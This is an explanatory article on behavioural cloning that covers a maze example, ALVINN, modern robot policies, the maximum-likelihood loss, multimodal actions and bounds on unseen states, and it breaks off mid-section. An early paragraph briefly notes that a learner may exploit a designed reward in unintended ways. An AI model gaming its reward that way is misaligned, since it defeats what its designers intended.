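# Behavioural cloning: the maximum-likelihood objective, unseen states and image inputs

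## Learning a policy from an expert's recorded actions

Behavioural cloning (BC) is a machine learning method in which a program learns a task by predicting what an expert did. The expert, either a person or another program, performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action that followed. The learner then trains on these recordings, with the situation as input and the action as the correct answer, much as an image classifier trains on labelled photographs. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions in any situation the learner meets. Engineers used the method around 1990 to steer a van, and now use it mostly to control robots.

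Learning from an expert's recorded actions is appealing partly because the alternatives are awkward. There are usually far too many situations for a programmer to write down the right action for each. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, but this trial and error can be costly or unsafe on a physical machine. Somebody must also design the reward, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warns that a learner may exploit it in ways the designer did not want. Some skills are also easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

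### A maze as a sequential decision problem

In a sequential decision problem, each action changes the situation in which the learner must choose the next one. For example, a robot must find its way through a five-by-five maze with columns a to e and rows 1 to 5. It starts at a1, in the bottom left corner, and must reach the goal at e5, in the top right. Inner walls block some moves between neighbouring cells. At every step, a camera above the maze takes a picture, and the robot moves up, down, left or right.

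The *state*, written s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. As long as the walls don't move, the robot's cell is enough, because how the robot reached b1 doesn't affect where a move from b1 will take it. The *transition* rule P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this maze that probability is always 0 or 1, because a move into an open cell always succeeds and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A run lasts H steps, say 20, and a robot that reaches the goal early stays there. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

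The expert drives right along the bottom row to e1, then up the right-hand column, reaching the goal in eight moves. Cell b2, just above b1, is a dead end.

Suppose a learned policy copies the expert exactly, except that at b1 it goes up one time in ten. At step 1 the robot is at a1 and at step 2 it is at b1, as the expert would be. At step 3 it is at c1 with probability 0.9 and in the dead end with probability 0.1. Writing dₜ(s) for the probability that the robot is in state s at step t, the general rule is

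dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ dₜ(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a).

The average of dₜ over the H steps is the distribution of states that the policy visits. Each dₜ depends on the policy, so a mistake can change which states come next, whereas a wrong label in image classification has no influence on the next photograph. The learner's distribution therefore gives state b2 a positive probability even though the expert's gives it zero.

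### States, observations and configurations

The robot in the maze receives a picture as input, rather than the state "b1". The picture is an *observation*, the information available to the policy. Where the difference matters, π takes the observation o instead of the state s. An observation may contain less information than the state. Gammelli and colleagues mention a satellite positioning sensor that gives a robot's position but not its heading, and Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while its mass and friction remain uncertain. An observation may also contain much more than the state, such as the colour of the maze floor, which fills most of the picture but doesn't affect where any move leads.

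A *configuration* is one setting of the features that can vary between one environment and another but stay fixed during a run. Strictly speaking, some of these features belong to the state, because a wall plainly bears on what happens next. It is still convenient to keep what changes from step to step apart from what somebody set up beforehand. In the maze the main ones are these ("up" always refers to the maze, however the camera hangs):

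| Feature | Changes where a move leads? | Changes the picture? | Can change the right move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall layout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floor colour | No | Yes | No |
| Camera position | No | Yes | No |
| Floor friction | Yes, if the robot slides past a cell | Perhaps not at all | Yes |

A policy that has to work in more than one configuration must therefore react to a moved wall but not to new paint.

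### What a demonstration contains

A *demonstration* is a recorded run of the expert, consisting of each state or observation and the action taken there, in order, until the run ends. A dataset holds N demonstrations. In the notation of Gammelli and colleagues, each run can also include a "context", such as a description of the task or the configuration in which it took place. BC usually splits the runs into separate state-action pairs.

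Ten demonstrations in the maze yield 80 state-action pairs before the goal, but only eight are distinct because the expert takes the same route every time. The robot might have to move from any of the 24 cells other than the goal, and 16 of these are *unseen states*, meaning that they occur in no demonstration. *Coverage* is the share of the states the robot meets in use that also occur in the demonstrations. For the faulty policy above, coverage is 90 per cent at step 3.

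The records also contain no rewards. They show that the expert moved right at b1, but not whether going up would have been a disaster, a small delay or just as good. They don't include the expert's reasons either. The expert may have avoided b2 because it is a dead end, or may always follow the outer wall. Both habits produce the same eight pairs here but lead to different moves in another maze. Finally, the records don't show what the expert would have done in places it didn't visit, such as b2, although someone watching could have asked.

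Two related methods try to help the learner in states the recordings don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then looks for a policy that earns a high reward. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, BC would learn to turn right at a certain crossroads, while inverse reinforcement learning might learn that the driver prefers fast roads with few stop signs, which gives some guidance at a crossroads the driver never visited. In interactive imitation, the expert is available during training to give the right action in states that the learner itself has reached. Plain BC only fits a policy to the recordings, without inferring a reward or consulting the expert again.

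### ALVINN, 1988 to 1991

The problem of unrecorded situations already arose with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), the best-known early application of behavioural cloning. ALVINN was a small network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The version Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988 took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and had a row of 45 output units, each representing a turn of a different sharpness. It learned from 1,200 artificial road images and did not yet imitate a driver. The correct output for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

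Pomerleau used artificial road images because a set of real ones would have to be large and varied, and would have to be collected again if something such as the camera angle changed. In the same paper, he considered training the network on a human's driving instead, but foresaw a problem, because the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

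By 1990, training used a human driver instead of a simulator. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes Pomerleau's scheme, in which a person drove the van while the network learned to match their current steering direction from the current camera image. The network was smaller than before, with 960 inputs, five hidden units, 30 outputs and fewer than 5,000 connections. Its target was a smooth hill of activity across the outputs, centred on the driver's steering direction, so that slightly different views of a road had only slightly different targets.

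A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no pictures of the road from too far left and no examples of steering back from there. The network needs those examples because it will sometimes stray when it drives by itself.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes software that altered camera images to supply missing training examples. It shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, producing 14 extra pictures of the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line. It moved nearby parts of the scene further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. The software also corrected the steering direction for each picture. In the 1990 paper, which rotated the images as well, the right direction is the one that brings the van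 back to the point ahead that the driver was steering towards. Keeping a store of 200 recent examples prevented a long straight stretch from overwriting what the network had learned about bends.

Pomerleau reports that after training on about five minutes of human driving at four miles an hour, the network drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that were not in its training data. The trick depends on using simple geometry to work out how to steer back, which is possible on a road but not in the maze. One could easily paint the robot into b2 in a copy of the picture, but the correct move from there depends on the walls, so somebody who knows the way would have to supply it.

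### Robot policies in 2026

Behavioural cloning, once used to steer a single van, is now the usual starting point for large-scale robot control. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, state that such control now relies mainly on behavioural cloning and imitation learning. The typical system is a vision-language-action model, a large network already trained on images and text that engineers train further to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Most such models predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out without using new camera images.

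*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. The model is trained to assign high probability to the recorded actions, given the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a description of the task. The recordings include failed attempts and runs by earlier robot policies, so they are not all expert demonstrations. They are labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, and when the model is in use, the operator asks for a fast, high-quality run. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model with the same kind of objective, trained first on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation that people recorded with hand-held grippers, and then on about 10,000 hours that came largely from robots. The total is more than a million times ALVINN's five minutes.

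There are alternatives to cloning. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry to a contest for simulated household robots, notes that engineers still widely use *π0.5*, an older relative of *π0.7*, as a base for further training. But for 14 tasks the entry uses an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, which could solve some tasks that the learned policy could not.

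### Two kinds of shift

A policy can receive unfamiliar inputs for two reasons, and the literature often calls both distribution shift. In *policy-induced shift*, the environment is the same as in the demonstrations, but the policy's departures from the expert take it to new states. Examples are the robot that turns up at b1 and ends up in b2, and the van that drifts off the middle of the road. In *configuration shift*, the environment differs from those in the demonstrations, for example because somebody has moved a wall, repainted the floor, tilted the camera or polished the ground.

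The two problems differ in what the expert would see in the robot's place. The expert would never see b2 in the unchanged maze, but in the repainted maze it would see the new colour from the first step and still drive to the goal. One problem can also lead to the other within a single run, as when a new floor colour causes a wrong move at b1 and that move leads into a cell that no demonstration contains.

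ALVINN had both problems. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the direction of training but swerved from side to side in the opposite direction, because it had learned to rely on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting and rotating the training images did not prevent this, since the ditch was still on the right of the road in every altered image. Conversely, varying the appearance of the images does not add missing states. A thousand faultless runs from a1 through mazes with the same walls and a thousand different floor colours would not include a single move out of b2.

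## The training objective: making the expert's actions likely

Behavioural cloning chooses a policy by maximum likelihood. Among the policies the learner can represent, it looks for the one that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The terms describing how the environment works drop out of the calculation, which leaves a simple average over state-action pairs.

### From whole runs to single actions

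Write a demonstration as τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H), and suppose that a policy π had been driving instead of the expert. For the same run to occur, the robot would have had to start in s₁, π would have had to choose a₁ there, that move would have had to lead to s₂, and so on to the end. The probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of these events:

p_π(τ) = P₀(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_H|s_H),

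where P₀ gives the probability of each starting state. In the five-by-five maze, every start and transition factor is 1. A policy that copies the expert exactly therefore gives the expert's eight moves a probability of 1. The faulty policy that goes up at b1 one time in ten gives them 0.9, and gives all ten demonstrations together 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which policy scores highest. The terms then fall into two groups:

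log p_π(τ) = [log P₀(s₁) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)] + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

The bracket contains only the recorded states and actions and the rules of the environment, so it has the same value for every policy. If the floor were slippery and the robot had slid past a cell in one run, the small probability of that slide would make the run less likely under all policies by the same factor. The bracket can't affect the choice between policies, and it drops out. Adding up the remaining terms over the N demonstrations, dividing by the number of pairs M and reversing the sign gives the loss that BC minimises:

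L(π) = −(1/M) Σ log π(a|s), summed over all recorded pairs (s, a).

This is the *cross-entropy loss*, or log loss. If the policy receives pictures instead of states, the probability of each picture drops out in the same way and o replaces s. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole runs, and derive their statistical guarantees for BC from this.

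Because L leaves out the transition terms, the learner needs no simulator and no model of how the robot moves. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the demonstrations alone are enough to minimise L. But the transition terms were also the only part of the formula that described where an action leads.

### Ten decisions at one junction

The expert in the small maze always takes the same route, so the best fit gives each of its moves a probability of 1 and the loss is zero. Now take a larger maze in which two routes lead from a junction to the goal. In ten visits to the junction, the expert went up eight times and left twice. The average loss there is

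−0.8 log π(up) − 0.2 log π(left).

The four probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability on down or right leaves less for the moves the expert made. Moving a little probability from left to up lowers the first term at a rate of 0.8/π(up) and raises the second at a rate of 0.2/π(left). At the minimum these rates are equal, so π(up) is four times π(left). The best fit is therefore π(up) = 0.8 and π(left) = 0.2, the frequencies with which the expert made the two moves. The table compares this policy with some others, using natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats.

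| Policy at the junction | Up | Left | Down | Right | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Nearly always up | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Coin toss between up and left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

A robot that always went up would reach the goal every time, but it would have the worst possible loss because it gives zero probability to an action the expert took. The loss measures how well a policy predicts the expert's actions, not how well it gets through the maze.

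The result holds in general when the learner can set the probabilities in each state separately, as in a lookup table. If the expert was in state s a total of n(s) times and took action a on n(s,a) of those occasions, the best fit is

π(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s).

In an unseen state both counts are zero, and the formula gives no answer.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Even the best policy at the junction has a loss of 0.50 nats, and no amount of training can lower it. This remainder is the entropy of the expert's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Anything above it comes from the difference between the learner and the expert, which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

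KL(π_E‖π) = Σₐ π_E(a|s) log [π_E(a|s) / π(a|s)],

where π_E is the expert's policy. It is zero when the two policies agree in state s and positive otherwise. If the expert's true probabilities at the junction are 0.8 and 0.2, the uniform guess has a divergence of 0.89 nats, and 0.50 + 0.89 = 1.39.

With unlimited demonstrations, L equals the expert's average entropy plus the average KL divergence from expert to learner, both averaged over the states the expert visits. This identity appears in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023), among other places. The entropy doesn't depend on the learner, so minimising the cross-entropy selects the same policy as minimising the divergence. The same policy also minimises the divergence between the expert's whole runs and the learner's, because *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) shows that this is the sum of the divergences at the individual steps.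 *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) derives the BC objective from this divergence between runs.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies gives KL(π‖π_E), which is only 0.22 nats for the robot that always goes up, but infinite for the uniform guess, because the expert never goes down or right. A learner that minimised this version could commit to one good route. But for whole runs, the swapped divergence is an average over the learner's own runs, which recordings of the expert don't include.

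### How training changes the policy

A neural network has no table of counts. For each state it computes a score z for every action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single recorded pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of action b is

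∂L/∂z_b = π(b|s) − 1 if b is the expert's action, and π(b|s) if it isn't.

Each training step moves the scores in the opposite direction to this derivative. The score of the expert's action goes up in proportion to one minus its current probability, and every other action's score goes down in proportion to that action's current probability. The correction is therefore large when the model confidently predicts a wrong action, and close to zero when it already gives the expert's action a probability near one.

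Averaged over the ten visits to the junction, the derivative of the loss with respect to each action's score is the policy's probability minus the expert's frequency. Starting from the uniform guess, it is −0.55 for up, +0.05 for left and +0.25 for both down and right. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, changes the probabilities to about 0.41 for up, 0.22 for left and 0.18 each for down and right, and lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.02 nats. The changes shrink as the probabilities approach the expert's frequencies, but down and right never quite reach zero, since that would take infinitely low scores.

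In a real network the same weights produce the scores for every state, so a correction at the junction also changes the policy elsewhere, including in cells the expert never entered.

Foster and colleagues note that language models learn from text with the same loss. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the end. The demonstrations are existing texts, so a model that has learned to continue them is in this sense a behavioural clone of their writers.

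### Continuous actions and the average of two routes

A steering angle or the position of a robot's joint can take any value within a range, so the policy needs a probability density instead of four separate probabilities. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the usual choices as cross-entropy for discrete actions and the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, or bell curve, for continuous ones. In the simplest version, which Loquercio, in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, uses as the standard example, the network predicts the centre μ(s) of the curve and its width σ stays fixed. For a single continuous action the loss on one pair is then

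−log π(a|s) = (a − μ(s))² / 2σ² + constant.

Because σ is fixed, minimising this is the same as minimising the squared error between the predicted action and the expert's, which makes BC ordinary regression. The μ that minimises the average squared error is the mean of the recorded actions, just as the best table entry was their frequency.

The mean is a sensible prediction when the recorded actions scatter around one good value. But suppose a robot faces an obstacle that the expert passed on the left in half the demonstrations, steering at −30 degrees, and on the right in the other half, steering at +30 degrees. The mean is 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. This prediction has an average squared error of 900, against 1,800 for always steering left or always steering right, so regression selects the collision over either safe route. The problem comes from the Gaussian's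 single peak rather than from maximum likelihood itself, which gave "up" and "left" separate probabilities at the maze junction.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with two, four, 16 and 16 valid routes between obstacles. Each policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task, received one image at the start and had to predict the whole 60-step path. The regression policy showed the averaging problem in every task and never succeeded. Its loss appears to have been absolute rather than squared error, which favours the median over the mean. But when demonstrations split evenly between two routes, every value between them, including the mean, gives the same absolute error.

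The same group tested a real robot on grasping bowel tissue in a model abdomen, on either side of a region it was not to touch. The 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. Regression again failed in every trial. Another policy learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85 per cent of the time, so a robot can succeed without learning all of the expert's different actions, as long as it doesn't average them.

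### Policies that can represent several routes

One remedy is to divide the range of each action coordinate into bins and return to cross-entropy. Loquercio describes a common scheme with 256 bins per coordinate. The model can then assign high probability to both left and right, and little to the actions in between. However, the bins limit precision, and the loss no longer reflects that 0.1 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.5. ALVINN's hill-shaped training target kept some of that information. If a model predicts each coordinate independently, it can also combine the speed for one route with the steering for another. A model can avoid this by predicting the coordinates one after another, each given the ones before, as a language model predicts words.

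A mixture model keeps the actions continuous and adds several Gaussians, each with its own centre and weight. The loss is still −log π(a|s), but one Gaussian can fit the left route and another the right.

Diffusion and flow models, now the most popular choice in robot learning, generate an action from random noise. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a flow model. Each training example combines a recorded action a with a random noise value z, using a time t between 0 and 1, to form the blend ta + (1 − t)z. The network receives this blend, the time and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To generate an action, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps, nine in the paper's experiments. The training loss is again a squared error, but the network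 averages directions at a given blend instead of final actions, so the policy can reach the left route or the right one depending on where the noise starts.

In the navigation tasks of Datres and colleagues, policies of these two kinds succeeded in 89 to 100 per cent of runs with two or four routes, but only 41 to 49 per cent with 16. The policies found nearly all of the routes, so missed routes don't explain the failures. A network that turns noise into actions smoothly can't jump between routes, so it must either change very sharply between them or turn some of the noise into invalid paths that run between routes. On the 16-route tasks, much of the noise led to such paths.

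Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, found a similarly mixed result. In a test where the policy had to pick a point inside any one of several shapes in a picture, regression missed by 4.02 units on average and diffusion by 0.68. But in a driving simulator with several crossroads and no marked route, the regression policy's best average distance was 125 units, compared with 52 for the plain diffusion policy. Adding a regression loss when training the diffusion policy raised its best average to 305. Diffusion also took 32 seconds to choose 100 actions, while regression took five.

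Conflicting actions may be less common in robot data than these tests suggest. Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow models on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, and found clear gaps only on a few tasks that demanded high precision. They also averaged 64 actions sampled from a flow policy at each step. This should have ruined the policy if it had learned two separate routes, but success on three tasks fell by only two to four percentage points. They then recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise set to zero, so that each observation had just one action. A flow model trained on these still beat regression by 72 per cent to 64, compared with 78 to 58 on the original human data. The narrower gap means conflicting actions may be part of the cause, but most of the explanation must lie elsewhere. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage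 to adding noise during training and correcting the network at each of several steps. A two-step policy with these features matched the flow models without learning a distribution.

The likely reason is that two demonstrations seldom contain nearly the same observation. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left has usually approached it slightly differently from one who passes on the right, and a network can use that difference to choose between the two actions. Datres and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by grouping similar observations and counting the distinct actions that followed. They estimated 1.0 to 1.2 distinct actions per observation for five simulated benchmarks, compared with 2.3 for the tissue-grasping data at the longer of two prediction lengths. Averaging is therefore a serious fault when the data contain conflicting actions, but many standard benchmarks hardly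 test for it.

### What the loss weighs

Grouping the pairs by state shows how much each part of the data matters. With unlimited demonstrations,

L(π) = Σₛ d_E(s) Σₐ π_E(a|s) · (−log π(a|s)),

where d_E(s) is the share of its time that the expert spends in state s. A state counts in proportion to the expert's visits, however important the decision there may be. If 990 of 1,000 recorded pairs come from plain corridors and ten from the junction, a policy that guesses uniformly at the junction adds less than 0.009 nats to the total. A state that the expert never visits has a weight of zero. In use, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, the states come from the learner's own behaviour, so the weights that would matter for its performance are different ones.

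Within a state, the loss depends only on the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. In the small maze, a policy that goes right at b1 with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats there, however the remaining 0.1 is divided among the other actions. If the robot goes down, it bumps into the outer wall and loses one step. If it goes left, it returns to a1 and loses two. If it goes up, it enters the dead end at b2, where the policy has no demonstrations to learn from. Since the loss doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, a low loss on new demonstrations is only weak evidence that the policy will succeed at the task.

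Squared error has the same limitation. A steering error of two degrees to the left adds as much to the loss as an error of two degrees to the right, even when the road has a ditch on one side.

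## States that the demonstrations never reach

Because the cloning loss gives no weight to states outside the demonstrations, two policies that act alike in the recorded states have the same loss, even if they do opposite things everywhere else. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, make this point for a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The argument runs as follows:

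1. The probability that a policy gives to a demonstration depends only on its actions in the states of that demonstration.
2. A policy that copies a deterministic expert in all those states gives every recorded action a probability of 1, and no policy can do better.
3. If the learner can set its action in each state separately, as in a lookup table, copying the expert in the recorded states puts no limit on its actions in the others.
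4. All policies that copy the expert in the recorded states therefore tie for the highest likelihood, whatever they do elsewhere.

In the five-by-five maze, the demonstrations determine the move in eight cells and leave 16 open. Each of those 16 cells allows four moves, so 4¹⁶ deterministic policies, or about 4.3 billion, fit the recordings perfectly, with a loss of zero. One goes down from b2 and rejoins the expert's route, while another goes up, hits the wall and stays there for the rest of the run. Ten thousand more recordings of the same route would not distinguish between them. A programmer can add a rule for unseen states that doesn't come from the likelihood, such as choosing at random, which Rajaraman and colleagues do in an algorithm called MIMIC-EMP.

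If the robot always starts at a1 and every move succeeds, the tie does no harm, because all 4.3 billion tied policies reach the goal in eight moves without entering an unseen cell. The tie matters when the robot ends up in an unseen cell because it started elsewhere, slipped on a wet floor or copied the expert imperfectly. The expert can also start elsewhere or slip, so enough demonstrations would eventually include the cells it reaches in these ways.

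### How much the demonstrations miss

Suppose that at a given step the expert is in state s with probability p. The chance that N independent demonstrations all miss s at that step is (1 − p)^N. A new run by the expert is in s with probability p, so the expected probability that it is in a state the demonstrations missed is

U = Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ)^N.

Statisticians call this the expected missing mass. A state that the expert hardly ever enters adds little to the sum, and so does a common one, because the demonstrations almost certainly contain it. States with p = 1/(N + 1), which the expert would visit about once in N runs, add the most. Even these add less than 1/(eN) each, where e is about 2.72, so the total is at most |S|/(eN). Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove this bound and show that, once N exceeds the number of states, no bound that holds for all distributions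 can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

If there are 10,000 equally likely states, the sum is simply (1 − 1/10,000)^N. After 1,000 independent visits, about 90 per cent of the probability is still unseen. After 10,000 visits, one for each state on average, 37 per cent is unseen because many visits repeat earlier ones. After 100,000 visits almost nothing is left. Uneven distributions behave quite differently:

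| Distribution over 10,000 states | Unseen after 1,000 visits | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| One state has 90%, the others share 10% equally | 9.9% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| 100 states share 99% equally, the others share 1% equally | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

When a few states are common, a small dataset covers most of what the expert meets, but the remainder shrinks very slowly. In the last row, a hundred times as many visits barely reduce the unseen share. Berend and Kontorovich show that equal probabilities are the worst case when N is at most roughly the number of states. For larger N, the worst case is one common state and many equally rare ones, as in the second row. With infinitely many states there is no general rate, because for any rate of decline towards zero, some distribution's unseen share declines more slowly.

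These figures assume that visits are independent, but successive steps of one run are not. A run that begins in one corner of a large maze will spend its next few steps near that corner. For a given step, N is therefore the number of demonstrations rather than the number of state-action pairs, and 500 runs of 20 steps do not provide 10,000 independent visits.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities of the states, but the recordings can be used to estimate the chance that the next visit is to an unseen state. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the share of recorded visits that went to states seen exactly once. With 10,000 equally likely states and 1,000 visits, about 905 visits would go to such states, so the estimate would be about 90 per cent. In the small maze the expert visited each cell on its route ten times, so the estimate is zero. That is correct for further runs by the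 expert, but it doesn't apply to a learner that sometimes goes up at b1.

### From missing states to lost reward

Rajaraman and colleagues use the missing mass to bound how much reward a clone can lose. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps earns at most H. On the expert's own runs, a policy that copies a deterministic expert wherever it can makes mistakes only in states the demonstrations missed. Their expected probability is at most about |S|/N, and the expected loss of reward is therefore at most of the order

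min{H, |S|H²/N}.

One factor of H counts the steps at which the robot may meet an unseen state, and the other counts the steps whose reward it may then lose. The bound covers every policy in the tie. With the constant of 4/9 that Rajaraman and colleagues use for the missing mass, 10,000 states and 20 steps, the bound guarantees an expected loss of at most one unit of reward out of 20 after about 1.8 million demonstrations. Many environments need far fewer demonstrations, since the bound has to hold for every environment.

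To show that this worst case can occur, Rajaraman and colleagues also constructed an environment in which no learner can beat the bound by more than a constant factor. It has one common state, many rare states and a trap. Outside the trap, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state drawn from the same distribution every time. Any other action leads to the trap, which has no exit and no reward. Each rare state has a probability of 1/(N + 1), the value that adds most to the missing mass, so the demonstrations miss each one at a given step with a probability of about 37 per cent. The expert's action in each state is fixed by a separate random draw, so a learner in an unseen state can only guess.

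For example, suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations, 100 rare states, four actions and 20 steps. At each step outside the trap, the learner has a 3.7 per cent chance of being in a state that the demonstrations never reached, where it picks a wrong action three times out of four. On average it loses 4.9 of the 20 units of reward.

The same limit applies to a learner that can consult the expert during N practice runs. If it tries anything other than the expert's action, it falls into the trap and learns nothing more from that run. It can therefore do no better than follow the expert, which gives it the same information as N demonstrations. Where mistakes are easier to undo, consulting the expert could help much more.

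### Why the number of actions drops out

Discussions of this problem often compare the size of the dataset with the number of state-action pairs. For instance, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) write in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* that cloning can quickly fail in unseen states when the dataset is "small compared to the state-action space". However, the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues depends on the number of states, |S|, but not on the number of actions, |A|.

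One visit by a deterministic expert shows the learner the right action for that state, however many actions there are. In an unseen state, the number of actions affects only the chance of guessing correctly. A random guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|, which is a half with two actions and stays below one no matter how many are added. In the example with the trap, going from four actions to 1,000 raises the average loss from 4.9 to 6.2 units. Doubling the number of rare states while keeping four actions raises it to 8.4.

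Unlike in imitation learning, the number of actions matters in reinforcement learning, because the learner has to find out for itself which action earns the most. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. The best achievable loss of reward in reinforcement learning is of the order √(H³|S||A|/N), so a learner with ten times as many actions needs ten times as many runs to reach the same performance.

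The bound on the loss does not involve |A| even when the expert acts at random. Rajaraman and colleagues obtain |S|H² log N / N for any expert. Estimating the probabilities of many actions takes more data than recording a single one, and even with just one state, the error in the estimates can shrink as slowly as √(|A|/N). But a learner can earn as much as the expert without accurate estimates. Suppose that in each recorded state it repeats the action from the first demonstration that visited that state. Averaged over possible datasets, this earns the same reward as copying the recorded frequencies. If the expert also chose the learner's actions in unseen states, the learner would earn the expert's average reward, because every action would be a sample of the expert's behaviour. The expert's help makes a difference only in runs that reach an unseen state, so the loss again depends on the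 states missing from the demonstrations.

More accurately, the demonstrations are few compared with the number of states the expert may visit. Cells that the expert never enters have p = 0 and add nothing to the missing mass, however many there are. The result depends on recordings that include actions and on a learner that treats each state separately.

### What a neural network does in an unseen state

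Unlike a lookup table, a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so the third step of the argument above needs qualification. Still, a large network can usually fit the recorded actions with many different settings of its weights, and these settings can produce different outputs for b2. The likelihood doesn't distinguish between them, so the output for b2 depends on the network's design, the training procedure and whatever the network learned beforehand.

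The network's choice in an unseen state can be good or bad. A network trained on the small maze might learn to move right whenever the robot is in the lower part of the picture. In b2, the robot would then hit a wall, see the same picture again and repeat the move until the run ended. If d2 were open on its right side, the same habit would take the robot from d2 directly back to the expert's route at e2. A network that had already learned from thousands of other mazes might recognise b2 as a dead end and go down, but it could not have learned to do so from the eight recorded pairs.

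Experiments confirm that policies with equal losses can perform differently. Pan and colleagues found that their regression, flow and two-step policies had the same error on held-out demonstrations, but regression succeeded less often on tasks that required precision. They attribute the difference to the flow and two-step policies producing more plausible actions when observations were unfamiliar. They also disturbed the robot's actions slightly, so that it reached states near the recorded ones, and measured how much each policy's output changed. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, the regression policy was twice as sensitive as the flow policy. Network design affected success more than the choice between regression and flow.

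Training usually computes each update from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the weights. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that this noise hardly changed the cloning loss but made the reward over long runs swing sharply during training. Using a running average of the weights greatly reduced the swings. The paper attributes the swings to unstable dynamics that magnify tiny differences in action, so policies that act almost identically in every state can still earn very different rewards.

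Sometimes a network behaves much like a lookup table. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions. When the cup stood between two training positions, the policy almost exactly replayed the movement for one of the nearest positions. If it had learned how the movement depends on the position, it should have blended neighbouring movements. When the researchers replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement from the training data.

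This is one way to settle the tie, by treating an unfamiliar situation like the most similar recorded one. It works when similar-looking situations call for similar actions. The robot in this experiment could also take new pictures and correct itself along the way. The method would fail in the maze, because b2 looks almost the same as b1, where the expert goes right, but the only way out of b2 is down. He and colleagues limit their conclusion to small datasets and expect that a policy trained on far more demonstrations might generalise properly.

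### Using the rules of the environment

A learner that knows where each action leads has a principled way to choose among the tied policies. Rajaraman and colleagues study this case with an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, which is given the transition rule P and the distribution of starting states. It works in three stages:

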